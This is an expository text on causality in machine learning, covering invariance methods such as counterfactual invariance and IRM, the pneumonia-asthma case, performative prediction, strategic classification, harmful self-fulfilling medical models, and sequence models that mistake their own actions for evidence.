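The best linear prediction of Y from both inputs is (X₁ + σ²X₂)/(1 + σ²), which depends on σ² and so varies between environments. The weights on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 at σ² = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 at σ² = 20. If the model uses only X₁, the weight on X₁ is 1 in every environment. Only this predictor has bounded worst-case error, because an environment could set X₂ to an arbitrarily large value, such as a million.

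Ignoring X₂ protects against changes in its relation to Y, but it can greatly increase the error. At σ² = 10, the predictor based on X₁ alone has a mean squared error of 10, while the one that uses both inputs has an error of 0.91. If the noise in X₂ grows in deployment, the second predictor's error rises too, but it reaches 10 only when the variance of that noise has risen from 1 to 12. Ignoring X₂ is therefore sensible only if one expects its relation to Y to change a great deal.

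When every input is an effect of Y, the proposal leaves the model with no inputs it can use. A model that sees only the test result has no cause of the disease among its inputs, so it could only output the prevalence of 10% for everybody, and even that would be wrong in the hospital where the prevalence is 1%. The proposal happens to work in Colored MNIST because the shape of the digit determines the label (apart from the flips) and the label determines the colour. If the label instead recorded what the writer meant, the shape would also be an effect, and a model restricted to causes would have to ignore both shape and colour.

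### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues ask for something else, which makes sense in both directions. Write X(z) for the input as it would have been if Z had had the value z and nothing else had been different. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

For example, the predicted rating would stay the same if a review mentioned Hugh Grant instead of Adam Sandler. Such a predictor can use effects of Y as long as Z does not influence them.

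Nobody observes both versions of a review, so the definition can't be checked directly. But it implies a condition on ordinary data in which someone has recorded Z, and Veitch and colleagues prove that this condition depends on the causal direction and on how Z and Y came to correlate. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of":

| Task | Link between Z and Y | Condition on the predictor |
|---|---|---|
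| Anticausal | confounder, selection or both | f(X) ⊥ Z among cases with the same Y |
| Causal | confounder, no selection | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| Causal | selection, no confounder, association purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ Z among cases with the same Y |

"Purely spurious" means that, given Z and the part of X that Z does not influence, the rest of X contains no further information about Y.

The film reviews show why the anticausal condition holds the rating fixed. Suppose 90% of reviews of good films contain praise, and 10% of reviews of bad films do, whatever the genre. In the training data, 80% of romantic comedies and 20% of horror films are good. Then 74% of reviews of romantic comedies contain praise, against 26% of reviews of horror films. A predictor that uses only the presence of praise is counterfactually invariant to genre, yet its outputs correlate with genre because romantic comedies are more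 often good. Among good films alone, 90% of reviews in both genres contain praise.

Suppose an engineer requires f(X) ⊥ Z of this model. Its outputs must then have the same distribution for both genres. If the model still uses praise, it has to offset the difference between 74% and 26% by scoring the same words differently in each genre, which requires recognising the genre. Imposing the wrong condition can therefore make a model depend more on the attribute it was supposed to ignore.

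In the causal task with a confounder, it is a mistake to hold Y fixed. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all book reviews are positive, all other reviews are negative, half of each are detailed, and readers vote a review helpful if it is detailed or about a book. Detail is then independent of tone. But among the helpful reviews, all of the negative ones are detailed and only half of the positive ones are, because short book reviews are also voted helpful. A predictor that uses only detail would therefore violate the condition for anticausal tasks.

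If Z is a person's sex, f(X) ⊥ Z is the fairness criterion called demographic parity, and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is the one called equalized odds. The two usually conflict. Under the theorem, a predictor whose output would stay the same if the person's sex were different satisfies one or the other, depending on the causal structure.

Veitch and colleagues consider deployments where the causal graph and P(Y) are the same as in training, and only the confounder's distribution or the selection rule differs. In an anticausal task, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss in training also has the lowest expected loss of all such predictors in deployment. Causal tasks need extra assumptions, because the relation between the sound features and Y could otherwise differ between domains. The association must be purely spurious, whether it comes from selection or a confounder. With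 a confounder, the effects of the confounder and the input on Y must also be additive. The theorem does not cover changes in class frequencies, which need a separate correction.

Even with this guarantee, invariance is not always the best policy. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, and the detail makes it more helpful. An invariant predictor cannot use that detail because it depends on tone, even though it would be useful on every site.

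Veitch and colleagues enforce a condition by adding a penalty to the usual loss. The penalty measures the distance between the distributions of the model's outputs for different values of Z, either overall or separately for each value of Y. Computing it requires a record of Z, but data from one environment is enough. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, so a model could satisfy them and still change its answer when Z changes.

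They tried both penalties on BERT, a language model from 2018, with Amazon reviews of clothing. In one anticausal test, they attached a meaningless suffix to common words like "the" so that it correlated with the rating. With the right penalty, changing the suffix altered 1.4% of the predicted ratings. The lowest figure with the wrong penalty was 2.8%, and that model had lost accuracy. In another anticausal test, they swapped positive and negative adjectives where sentiment should not have mattered, and the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than it was with no penalty.

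Veitch and colleagues also tested accuracy after a shift. When they reversed the correlation between sentiment and helpfulness, the model without a penalty did worse than chance. The matching penalty made the models much more robust but somewhat reduced their accuracy on data like the training data. These experiments support the claim that the penalty should match the causal structure. However, the researchers created the shifts by selecting reviews or moving the threshold for "helpful", so that the shifts satisfied the theory's assumptions.

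### Invariant risk minimisation

Often nobody has recorded Z or even knows what it is. Arjovsky and colleagues instead use data from several environments, on the assumption that spurious correlations vary between them. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation Φ of the input, meaning a set of features computed from it, such that one classifier w on top of Φ is the best possible in every environment:

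minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every e.

Rᵉ is the expected loss in environment e. With log loss or squared error, the constraint means that the average Y for a given value of Φ(X) must be the same in all environments. In Colored MNIST, a red image has label 1 in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other, so colour violates the constraint. A digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 in 75% of cases in both environments.

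The constraint is hard to compute, since checking it means training a new classifier for each environment at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²],

where Φ is now the whole model, w is a single number that multiplies its output, and the gradient ∇ is with respect to w at w = 1. The gradient is zero if making all the outputs bolder or more timid would not reduce the loss in that environment. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

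For example, a model that predicts from colour in the pooled data outputs a probability of 85%, or log-odds of 1.73. The correct log-odds are 1.39 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second. Scaling the outputs down would help in the first and scaling them up would help in the second, so both gradients are nonzero. A model that predicts from shape outputs log-odds of 1.10, which is correct in both environments.

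With a single environment, the ordinary predictor would satisfy the constraint, because there would be no other environment to compare. It is less clear how many environments are enough. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that IRM works if the environments are diverse and their number grows in line with the number of input dimensions. They call this requirement pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

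### Where IRM fails

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of others, the environmental features, varies between environments. It assumes unlimited data from each environment. In the linear case, invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the right predictor only if there are more environments than dimensions of environmental features. Otherwise, its solution relies on environmental features, and there is a predictor that uses only those features and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. For example, ten hospitals would not be enough if the scanners, staff and paperwork varied in fifty independent ways. Colored MNIST has one environmental feature and two environments, which may be why IRM does so well on it.

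The result for nonlinear models is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that satisfies the penalty almost perfectly and behaves like the right predictor on nearly all training inputs. When the environmental features move far enough from their training values, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and its accuracy is close to zero if the correlations are reversed. The training data can't rule this predictor out, because they include almost no inputs on which it fails.

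IRMv1 has a further weakness of its own. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, report variants of Colored MNIST on which it fails. A version with two simple features shows how that can happen. Let the label Y, the shape D and the colour C each be +1 or −1. D agrees with Y in 90% of cases everywhere, and C agrees with Y in 80% of cases in one training environment and 75% in the other, with independent errors. Compare three rules by their squared error:

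| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Colour agrees with Y in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 D | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.625 D + 0.331 C | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary training: 0.692 D + 0.246 C | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The first two rules have a penalty of exactly zero in both training environments. The second has the lower training loss, so IRMv1 selects it for any λ and then does worse than ordinary training when the colours are reversed. The penalty only measures whether rescaling all the outputs by the same factor would lower the loss. The second rule violates the original constraint, because the average Y when D = 1 and C = −1 is 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other, but no common factor would fix this.

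**Label shift.** In anticausal tasks, IRM also has the problem with changing class frequencies mentioned earlier. If prevalence differs between hospitals, IRM cannot distinguish a sound disease test from a spurious feature, and strictly enforcing its constraint would discard the only useful input. Grunenwald and colleagues make this argument formally but did not test it, since classes were balanced in all their environments.

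Within that limit, their results for IRM are good. They trained only the last layer of a small language model, on two environments in which a planted shortcut agreed with the label to different degrees, and then reversed the shortcut. In one condition, for example, they inserted a class-specific word such as "pine" or "ash" before words like "the" and "of". IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of three datasets and three kinds of shortcut. On the anticausal dataset of film plots, the accuracies after the reversal were:

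| Source of the shortcut | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| The label produces it | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounder | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection | 20.9% | 70.1% |

The gains under confounding may be less secure than the others. When Grunenwald and colleagues searched for a value of λ, ordinary training had higher test accuracy than IRM under confounding on all three datasets and at every level of label noise. They also chose λ by test accuracy, which favours IRM, although IRM was not very sensitive to the choice.

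A planted shortcut is also easy for IRM to handle, because it is a single feature whose strength differs between the environments by design. Grunenwald and colleagues found that IRM also helped with a natural correlation, between gender and profession in biographies, where it raised average accuracy from 43% to 79%. But they had resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other. When they planted actors' names as a shortcut for the sentiment of film reviews, a strong penalty made the model much less sensitive to the names but lowered its overall accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%.

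*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a less favourable result for IRM on a coloured MNIST where the label has no causes. IRM did no better than ordinary training under either of two ways of dividing the data into environments, although a model trained on grey images worked perfectly.

### Methods for anticausal tasks

Comparing P(feature|Y) between environments, instead of P(Y|feature), avoids the difficulty with label shift. A method for anticausal tasks can therefore select features whose distribution given the label is the same in all environments, and correct for class frequencies later.

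The same criterion would be a poor choice in causal tasks. Arjovsky and colleagues note that it could solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, but would fail if some digits became more common in one environment, because that changes the distribution of shapes among images with the same label. IRM is robust to such a change. The right conditional to hold constant therefore depends on the causal direction, as it does in counterfactual invariance.

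Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, build a method on this criterion. They assume that the label and the environment both influence the input, as when a disease and a hospital's procedures both affect an X-ray. The model first learns a low-level representation that keeps both influences, then computes a high-level representation from it. For each label, a penalty pushes the average high-level representation to be the same across environments. A second penalty is meant to align the low-level features with the process by which the label produces the input. Measure theory lets them use the same framework for environments that completely replace a mechanism and those that only modify it, without a known causal graph.

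They report 84.4% accuracy on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, compared with 65.5% for the best method they tested against. They also report about 99% on coloured digits. That result can't be on the dataset of Arjovsky and colleagues, where a quarter of the labels are flipped and no rule that ignores colour can exceed 75%, so it is not comparable with IRM's 66.9%. The Camelyon17 result is more interesting, but a single gain on one medical dataset is weak evidence.

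Matching environments also differs from being invariant to a named attribute, even where the two conditions look the same. Veitch and colleagues give the example of reviews from several websites. One may want a prediction of quality to be invariant to the reviewer's tone, but there is no reason to assume that moving a review to another website would never change its quality.

Discarding unstable features may also be wasteful. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, also address the problem that anticausal tasks have no causes to predict from. Their method learns one set of features whose relation to the label is stable and another whose relation varies but can be relearned quickly in a new environment. In Colored MNIST, a few labelled test images would be enough to show that the colours are reversed, and colour would then predict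 the label with 90% accuracy, which is higher than shape can achieve.

### Do causal predictors transfer better?

The strongest evidence against choosing features by their causal role comes from tabular data. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) examined 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another. For each task, they compared models that used every feature with models restricted to the features they believed to be causes of the target, and with models restricted to a wider set of arguably causal features.

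In the first version of the paper, Nastl and Hardt report that the models with all features were more accurate in both the original domain and the new one, "without exception". The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to the new domain. This second finding is more damaging because any model may gain accuracy from extra inputs, but causal features were supposed to keep accuracy stable across domains. Methods designed to learn causal or invariant predictors did no better than standard models trained on the causal features. Algorithms that search for the causes automatically either failed to run or chose variables that worked no better than the hand-picked ones. The conclusions held when Nastl and Hardt varied which features they counted as causal.

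*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that models with all features did better because several of the features Nastl and Hardt classed as causal had a relation to the target that changed between domains, while some non-causal features had a stable one. On this view, Nastl and Hardt's study shows that the assumptions behind causal prediction did not hold in these datasets, but does not test what happens when they do.

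The reply is right about the theory but does not help someone who has to build a model. If experts select the causes of income or illness as well as they can, and a model trained on those causes is no more stable than one trained on all the features, then "use the causes" is poor advice for this kind of data, whatever the reason. Missing variables are a likely reason for the lack of improvement, as Liu and colleagues suspected for the census data.

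The result also fits the example with X₁ and X₂, where the noise in the effect had to become twelve times as large before a model predicted better without it. Moving a model from one region to another probably changes most relations by much less. Colored MNIST completely reverses a correlation, and ignoring a feature helps most in that case.

Neither kind of evidence is therefore enough to decide whether a model should use a given feature. A hospital that knows its scanner marks will be different next year has good reason to make its model ignore them. A developer who finds that a model scores answers higher for being long also has good reason to make it ignore length. When no such knowledge is available, the results on the 16 tasks suggest training on all the features and then measuring accuracy in the new domain.

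## Predictions used to choose actions

A model can predict accurately in every domain and still predict poorly what will happen if someone acts on its output. Matthews (2000) compared storks and births in 17 European countries. The correlation is 0.62, according to Priceonomics, and if storks and births were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur once in 125 times. Matthews warns against concluding that there is a 99.2% probability that storks deliver babies, which would be a version of the inverse fallacy. The births are national totals, so large countries tend to have more of both. Turkey has a stork count of 25,000 and about 1.6 million births, while Denmark has a count of 9 and 59,000 births.

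Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the number of storks could be a useful input for predicting the birth rate. But politicians could not use a model trained to do this to find out whether adding storks would raise the birth rate. The training relies on the assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and a country that released storks for that purpose would violate it.

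### Observing a value and setting it

The clerk's stamp was a first example of the gap between the observational conditional P(Y|X=x) and the interventional conditional P(Y|do(X=x)). In any purely anticausal task, X has no influence on Y, so

P(Y|do(X=x)) = P(Y) for every x.

More accurate predictors widen this gap. With a perfect test, the probability of disease after a positive result is 100%, but forging a positive result leaves the probability at 10%. An anticausal model's accuracy is therefore no evidence that changing its inputs would change the target.

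The two conditionals agree if the whole association between X and Y comes from the influence of X on Y. This holds in a causal task without confounders or selection. An experimenter can bring it about by assigning X at random.

A causal task with a confounder lies in between. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to severe cases (the counts are invented):

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug |
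|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 150 of 300 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| All cases | 240 of 400 (60%) | 430 of 600 (72%) |

The drug helps in both groups, yet patients who took it recovered less often, because 75% of them were severe cases, compared with 40% of all patients. Adjusting for severity replaces the first share with the second. With Z for the confounder,

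P(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z|x),

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z).

The second formula gives a recovery rate of 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 90% = 74% if everyone takes the drug and 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 80% = 60% if nobody does. The observed rates were 60% among people who took the drug and 72% among those who didn't, so someone relying on a model that accurately predicted recovery would have decided against a drug that works.

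No one can tell from the data whether a confounder is missing from the records. Adjustment also requires treated and untreated patients at each level of severity. If every severe case had received the drug, the records would not show how severe cases fare without it. Z must also not be an effect of the treatment. For example, adjusting for blood pressure measured after the patient takes the drug could remove part of the effect the doctor wants to estimate.

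Observational data alone can't show what an intervention would do. Fokoué (2026) concludes from this, in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, that nearly all current language models can only learn associations. That conclusion is much less clear than the premise, because the models' training text includes the results of clinical trials and other experiments and so isn't purely observational.

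### Asthma and the risk of death from pneumonia

The best-known medical case comes from a mid-1990s project that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The aim was to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One system learned human-readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

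The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

In terms of probabilities, with t for the treatment,

P(death|asthma) = Σ_t P(death|asthma, t) P(t|asthma).

The last factor is the hospitals' own practice. Suppose 30% of asthmatics would die if sent home and 6% would die in intensive care, and doctors send all of them to intensive care. The records then show a 6% risk of death. A model that predicts 6% is accurate and well calibrated as long as doctors keep doing so. If a hospital sends these patients home because the predicted risk is low, 30% of them will die.

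Under the hospitals' practice, having asthma led to better treatment and therefore to a lower risk of death, so asthma is not a spurious feature. The problem is that the model learned P(death|patient's record), while a hospital choosing the treatment needs P(death|patient's record, do(treat at home)).

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. The researchers nevertheless decided against using the networks on patients. They knew how to deal with asthma, for instance by dropping it as an input, but they worried that a network might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see, such as a low risk for pregnant women if they too received more aggressive care.

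Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up a separate, readable curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs. On 14,199 patients it had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than random forests at 0.846, and it too had learned that asthma lowers the risk. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get care earlier and more of it.

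An expert can delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. This removes the dangerous advice, but a redrawn curve is a medical judgment. If nearly all asthmatics went to intensive care, the records contain little information about how many would have died at home, and an experiment to find out would usually be unethical.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In the pneumonia case, the danger arises when doctors use the model to change treatment. Many predictions affect outcomes through the decisions based on them. If a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and therefore charges more interest, the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative if they influence the outcome they predict.

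Write θ for the parameters of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes after its deployment. In causal terms, D(θ) is the result of an intervention that sets the parameters to θ. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss under the distribution that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = expected loss of θ on data from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

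Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which works just as well as a story about loans. Suppose there are two equally large groups of customers, and that a customer in the first group defaults with probability

50% + 20% + 0.2 × (prediction − 50%).

The second group's default rate has the same formula, but with minus signs before 20% and 0.2, and with the first group's prediction in the brackets. If the bank starts by predicting 70% for the first group, 74% default. It retrains and predicts 74%, and then 74.8% default. The predictions converge to 75%, which matches the default rate and gives a squared error of 0.188. Predicting 83.3% instead lowers the error to 0.183. Only 76.7% then default, so the model is miscalibrated, but the default rate is further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Whether ordinary training would push a model towards influencing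 outcomes in this way is a separate question about the loss.

Retraining does not always converge. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50%, and otherwise all take it and cause a jam. The model then switches between forecasting a jam and forecasting none each time it is retrained.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the data distribution depends weakly enough on the model. Let ε be the largest shift in the data distribution per unit of change in the parameters, where the shift is the distance the probability mass must move. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss, and let β limit how fast its gradient changes with the parameters and the data. For any two models, one round of retraining multiplies the distance between their parameters by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, so the models approach a single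 stable point. Retraining can fail to converge if ε ≥ γ/β, if γ is zero, or if no finite β exists.

Stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small. When ε is larger, a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to such a model, and the loan example can be made to do the same. Suppose both groups would default half the time without the bank's influence, and the response to predictions is 0.8 instead of 0.2. Retraining leads to a prediction of 50% for everybody, with a squared error of 0.25. A bank that predicted certain default for one group and certain repayment for the other would see default rates of 90% and 10%, and an error of only 0.10. Performative risk measures only how well predictions match outcomes, so a bank can lower it by making outcomes worse, as it does here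 for the first group, whose default rate rises from 50% to 90%.

Later work has extended the convergence results. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves convergence for a broader class of problems by retraining on data from several earlier rounds instead of only the last. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as responding to the model's predictions instead of its parameters, which makes sense because people react to a model's outputs.

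It is harder to tell how often the conditions hold in practice. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records but simulated the customers' reactions. Their framework also assumes that deploying the same model at two different times has the same effect, which seems doubtful if people learn from experience.

### People who change their features

Some of the data's response to a model comes from people changing their features to get a better decision. Performative prediction assumes that the data change smoothly with the model. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that research on strategic classification instead models what people want and how much money or effort it takes them to change their features.

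Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use the example of a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who learn of this may contribute more. Miller and colleagues call this improvement if the work makes the applicants better programmers, and gaming if skilled programmers merely tend to contribute more, so that the extra contributions don't change an applicant's skill.

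Suppose that 20% of applicants are skilled, and that 80% of the skilled and 10% of the unskilled have many contributions. An applicant with many contributions then has a 67% chance of being skilled. After the company announces its rule, half of those with few contributions add enough to have many, so the share of applicants with many rises from 24% to 62%.

| | Skill leads to contributions | Contributions build skill |
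|---|---|---|
| Skilled applicants, before | 20% | 20% |
| Skilled applicants, after | 20% | 43% |
| Chance of skill given many contributions, after | 29% | 67% |

The second column assumes that there are no confounders and that the new contributors learn as much as the old ones did. Both columns start from the same joint distribution, so the company can't tell from its old records which column will apply. In the first column, the task is anticausal and the mechanism P(contributions|skill) has changed, so correcting for class frequencies would not fix the model.

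Miller and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable, because designing good incentives is at least as hard as discovering causes. Suppose a procedure could always find a rule that leads people to improve, or report that none exists. Take two variables with a direct causal link of unknown direction, and use the procedure to look for a rule that improves the second when people can change only the first. Such a rule exists if the first causes the second (under the mild assumption that some change of the cause improves the effect), but not if the second causes the first. The result therefore reveals which variable is the cause, which generally can't be determined from observational data.

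A rule that uses effects can still encourage improvement. An exam score is an effect of knowledge, but if cheating is difficult, the easiest way to raise the score is to study. Miller and colleagues give a formal example in which a rule based only on an effect leads to improvement, because changing the cause and the effect together takes less effort than changing the effect alone. Whether a rule encourages gaming depends on how hard each change is, as well as on the causal graph.

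Methods meant to encourage improvement need causal knowledge, and *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) mentions two approaches to getting it. One learns from how people respond to a series of rules, and the other uses the published rules as a source of outside variation. Both apply only to predicting numerical scores.

### Harmful models that stay accurate

A harmful model can stay accurate after deployment, so a hospital that monitors only accuracy may miss the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to restrict the treatment to those with the best chance of surviving six months. It trains a model on its records to predict survival from the tumour's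 growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours do worse, so they no longer get radiotherapy. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so these patients would have benefited most from the treatment.

With invented numbers for 500 patients of each kind, the result might look like this:

| | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
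| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Deaths among 1,000 patients | 500 | 600 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model causes 100 additional deaths, and its AUC rises because the two groups now differ more.

Conversely, a model's AUC can fall because using the model helped patients. Suppose that without treatment, 20% of a high-risk group and 5% of an equally large low-risk group have heart attacks. A hospital uses a model to identify the high-risk group and treats them, which halves their heart attack rate. The model's AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.59 because the two groups' rates are now closer. Someone who judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

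Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze a yes/no feature that divides patients into two groups, at a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, giving it only to the group with the higher prediction keeps the AUC the same or raises it under either earlier policy. The change is harmful if the hospital used to treat everyone, because some patients lose a useful treatment, and beneficial if it used to treat no one, because some patients gain one. High accuracy on the historical data does not rule out this harm.

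Checking calibration would detect a change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% now survive. But a beneficial model also becomes miscalibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it made no difference to patients' outcomes, either because it changed no treatments or because it changed them only where the treatment has no effect.

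Retraining would make matters worse, and further accuracy checks would not reveal the harm. The updated model predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the case for withholding radiotherapy from them looks stronger. The centre continues its policy, and these patients continue to die for lack of treatment. Their outcomes match the prediction, so the model is perfectly calibrated and the next round of retraining leaves it unchanged, which makes it performatively stable.

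These results are about a simple setting, and they don't show how many deployed models do harm. In simulations that support them, harmful models gained AUC at ordinary treatment effects. The pattern is also realistic, because doctors already use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients with a poor outlook too aggressively.

Finding out whether a model helps patients requires comparing their outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers have access to the model and others don't. Comparing outcomes at the same hospital before and after deployment is easier, but other treatments may have changed in the meantime. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrated on predictive performance rather than patients' outcomes.

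### When a prediction is enough

A natural objection is that people make good decisions from plain predictions all the time. Someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast doesn't need a causal model of rain. The objection is right about many decisions, and it is possible to state which ones. A decision-maker who sees x and values outcome y after action a at u(a, y) should choose the action with the highest

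Σ_y u(a, y) P(y|x, do(a)).

If the action has no influence on y, then P(y|x, do(a)) is the same for every action, and P(y|x) can replace it. For example, carrying an umbrella changes how wet a person gets, but not the probability of rain.

Doctors can often use a diagnosis to choose a treatment, even though diagnosis is anticausal, because treatment given today can't change whether the patient had the disease this morning. The doctor can combine P(disease|test) with what trials have shown about the treatment's effect on people with and without the disease.

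In a set of slides, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer setting aside money for next year's claims needs to know how many asthmatics will die under the usual care. If the insurer used the model to decide whose hospital stay to pay for, it would change that care, and the model would be as dangerous as in a hospital.

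A prediction is sometimes enough to choose an action even when the action affects the outcome. Suppose trials show that a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, whatever the patient's risk. It lowers a risk of 20% by 5 percentage points and a risk of 4% by only 1, so doctors who can't treat everyone should start with the patients at highest risk. This works if the model predicts the risk without treatment and the proportional benefit is the same for everybody. In the radiotherapy example, the proportional benefit differed between patients, and ranking them by predicted survival gave the treatment to those who gained nothing from it.

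## Models that treat their own actions as evidence

The doctor and the bank acted on a model's predictions, and a model that produces a sequence of actions also acts on its own. Each word a chatbot writes becomes part of the input for the next word, and a driving program may receive a record of its recent steering. If the model learned from records of people, those people usually had reasons for their earlier actions. The model may have no such reasons for its own, but the training conditional is the same whether a person or the model chose the earlier actions.

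### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a game in which one box contains a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert learns where it is and opens that box. A model trains on records of many games, which show the box opened and its contents but not what the expert knew. Half the records are "box 1, prize" and the other half are "box 2, prize".

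The model correctly gives each box a 50% chance of being opened by the expert. Once the expert has opened one, the model predicts a prize with certainty and is always right. When the model plays instead, it picks a box at random, in line with its 50–50 prediction, and still predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance is now 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion.

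Write Θ for the box that holds the prize and A for the box that the player opens. Then

P(prize|A=a) = Σ_θ P(prize|θ, a) P(θ|a) = 1,

P(prize|do(A=a)) = Σ_θ P(prize|θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2.

These are the two formulas from the drug example, with the location of the prize replacing the severity of the illness. The location is a confounder because it influences both the expert's choice and what the box contains. An expert's choice of box 2 is evidence of where the prize is, but a model's random choice of box 2 is not, so the model's action has to count as an intervention.

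More records of experts or a larger model would not help, because the 100% figure is correct for experts. If the model finds a frog, it is in a situation that never occurs in the records, so the training loss does not determine what it predicts next.

### Playing many rounds

In a longer game, the model gets feedback that could correct its mistake. Suppose the hidden variable θ stays fixed, and the expert's choice in each round depends only on θ. After actions a₁ to a_t and observations o₁ to o_t, the correct update is

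P(θ|do(a₁, …, a_t), o₁, …, o_t) ∝ P(θ) Πᵢ P(oᵢ|θ, aᵢ).

The training conditional contains an extra factor P(aᵢ|θ) for each round, which is the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen action aᵢ. The correct update uses the actions only to interpret the observations.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with what amounts to five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is good plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 first and wins nothing. The correct update lowers the probability that machine 3 is the good one from 20% to 7.7%. The training conditional raises it to 33%, because the choice of machine 3 also counts as evidence. An expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the good one, while a loss is only three times as likely if the machine is a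 bad one.

Three runs of 20 rounds are shown for each method. When past actions counted as evidence, the model settled on a bad machine in two of the three runs. In one of those two runs, it played the same bad machine 19 times and won five times. When past actions counted as interventions, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end of every run.

Three runs are only an illustration. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) simulated a very similar game for 2,000 rounds, 100 times per setting. They found sharp boundaries between settings in which the faulty model matched the expert and settings in which it kept repeating its first choice. A short calculation suggests why. With the numbers above, a model that has settled on a bad machine becomes more certain of it on average. If the machines paid out 95% and 5% of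 the time instead, the model would treat a loss as stronger evidence against the machine than its own choice was in favor, and on average it would move away from the bad machine.

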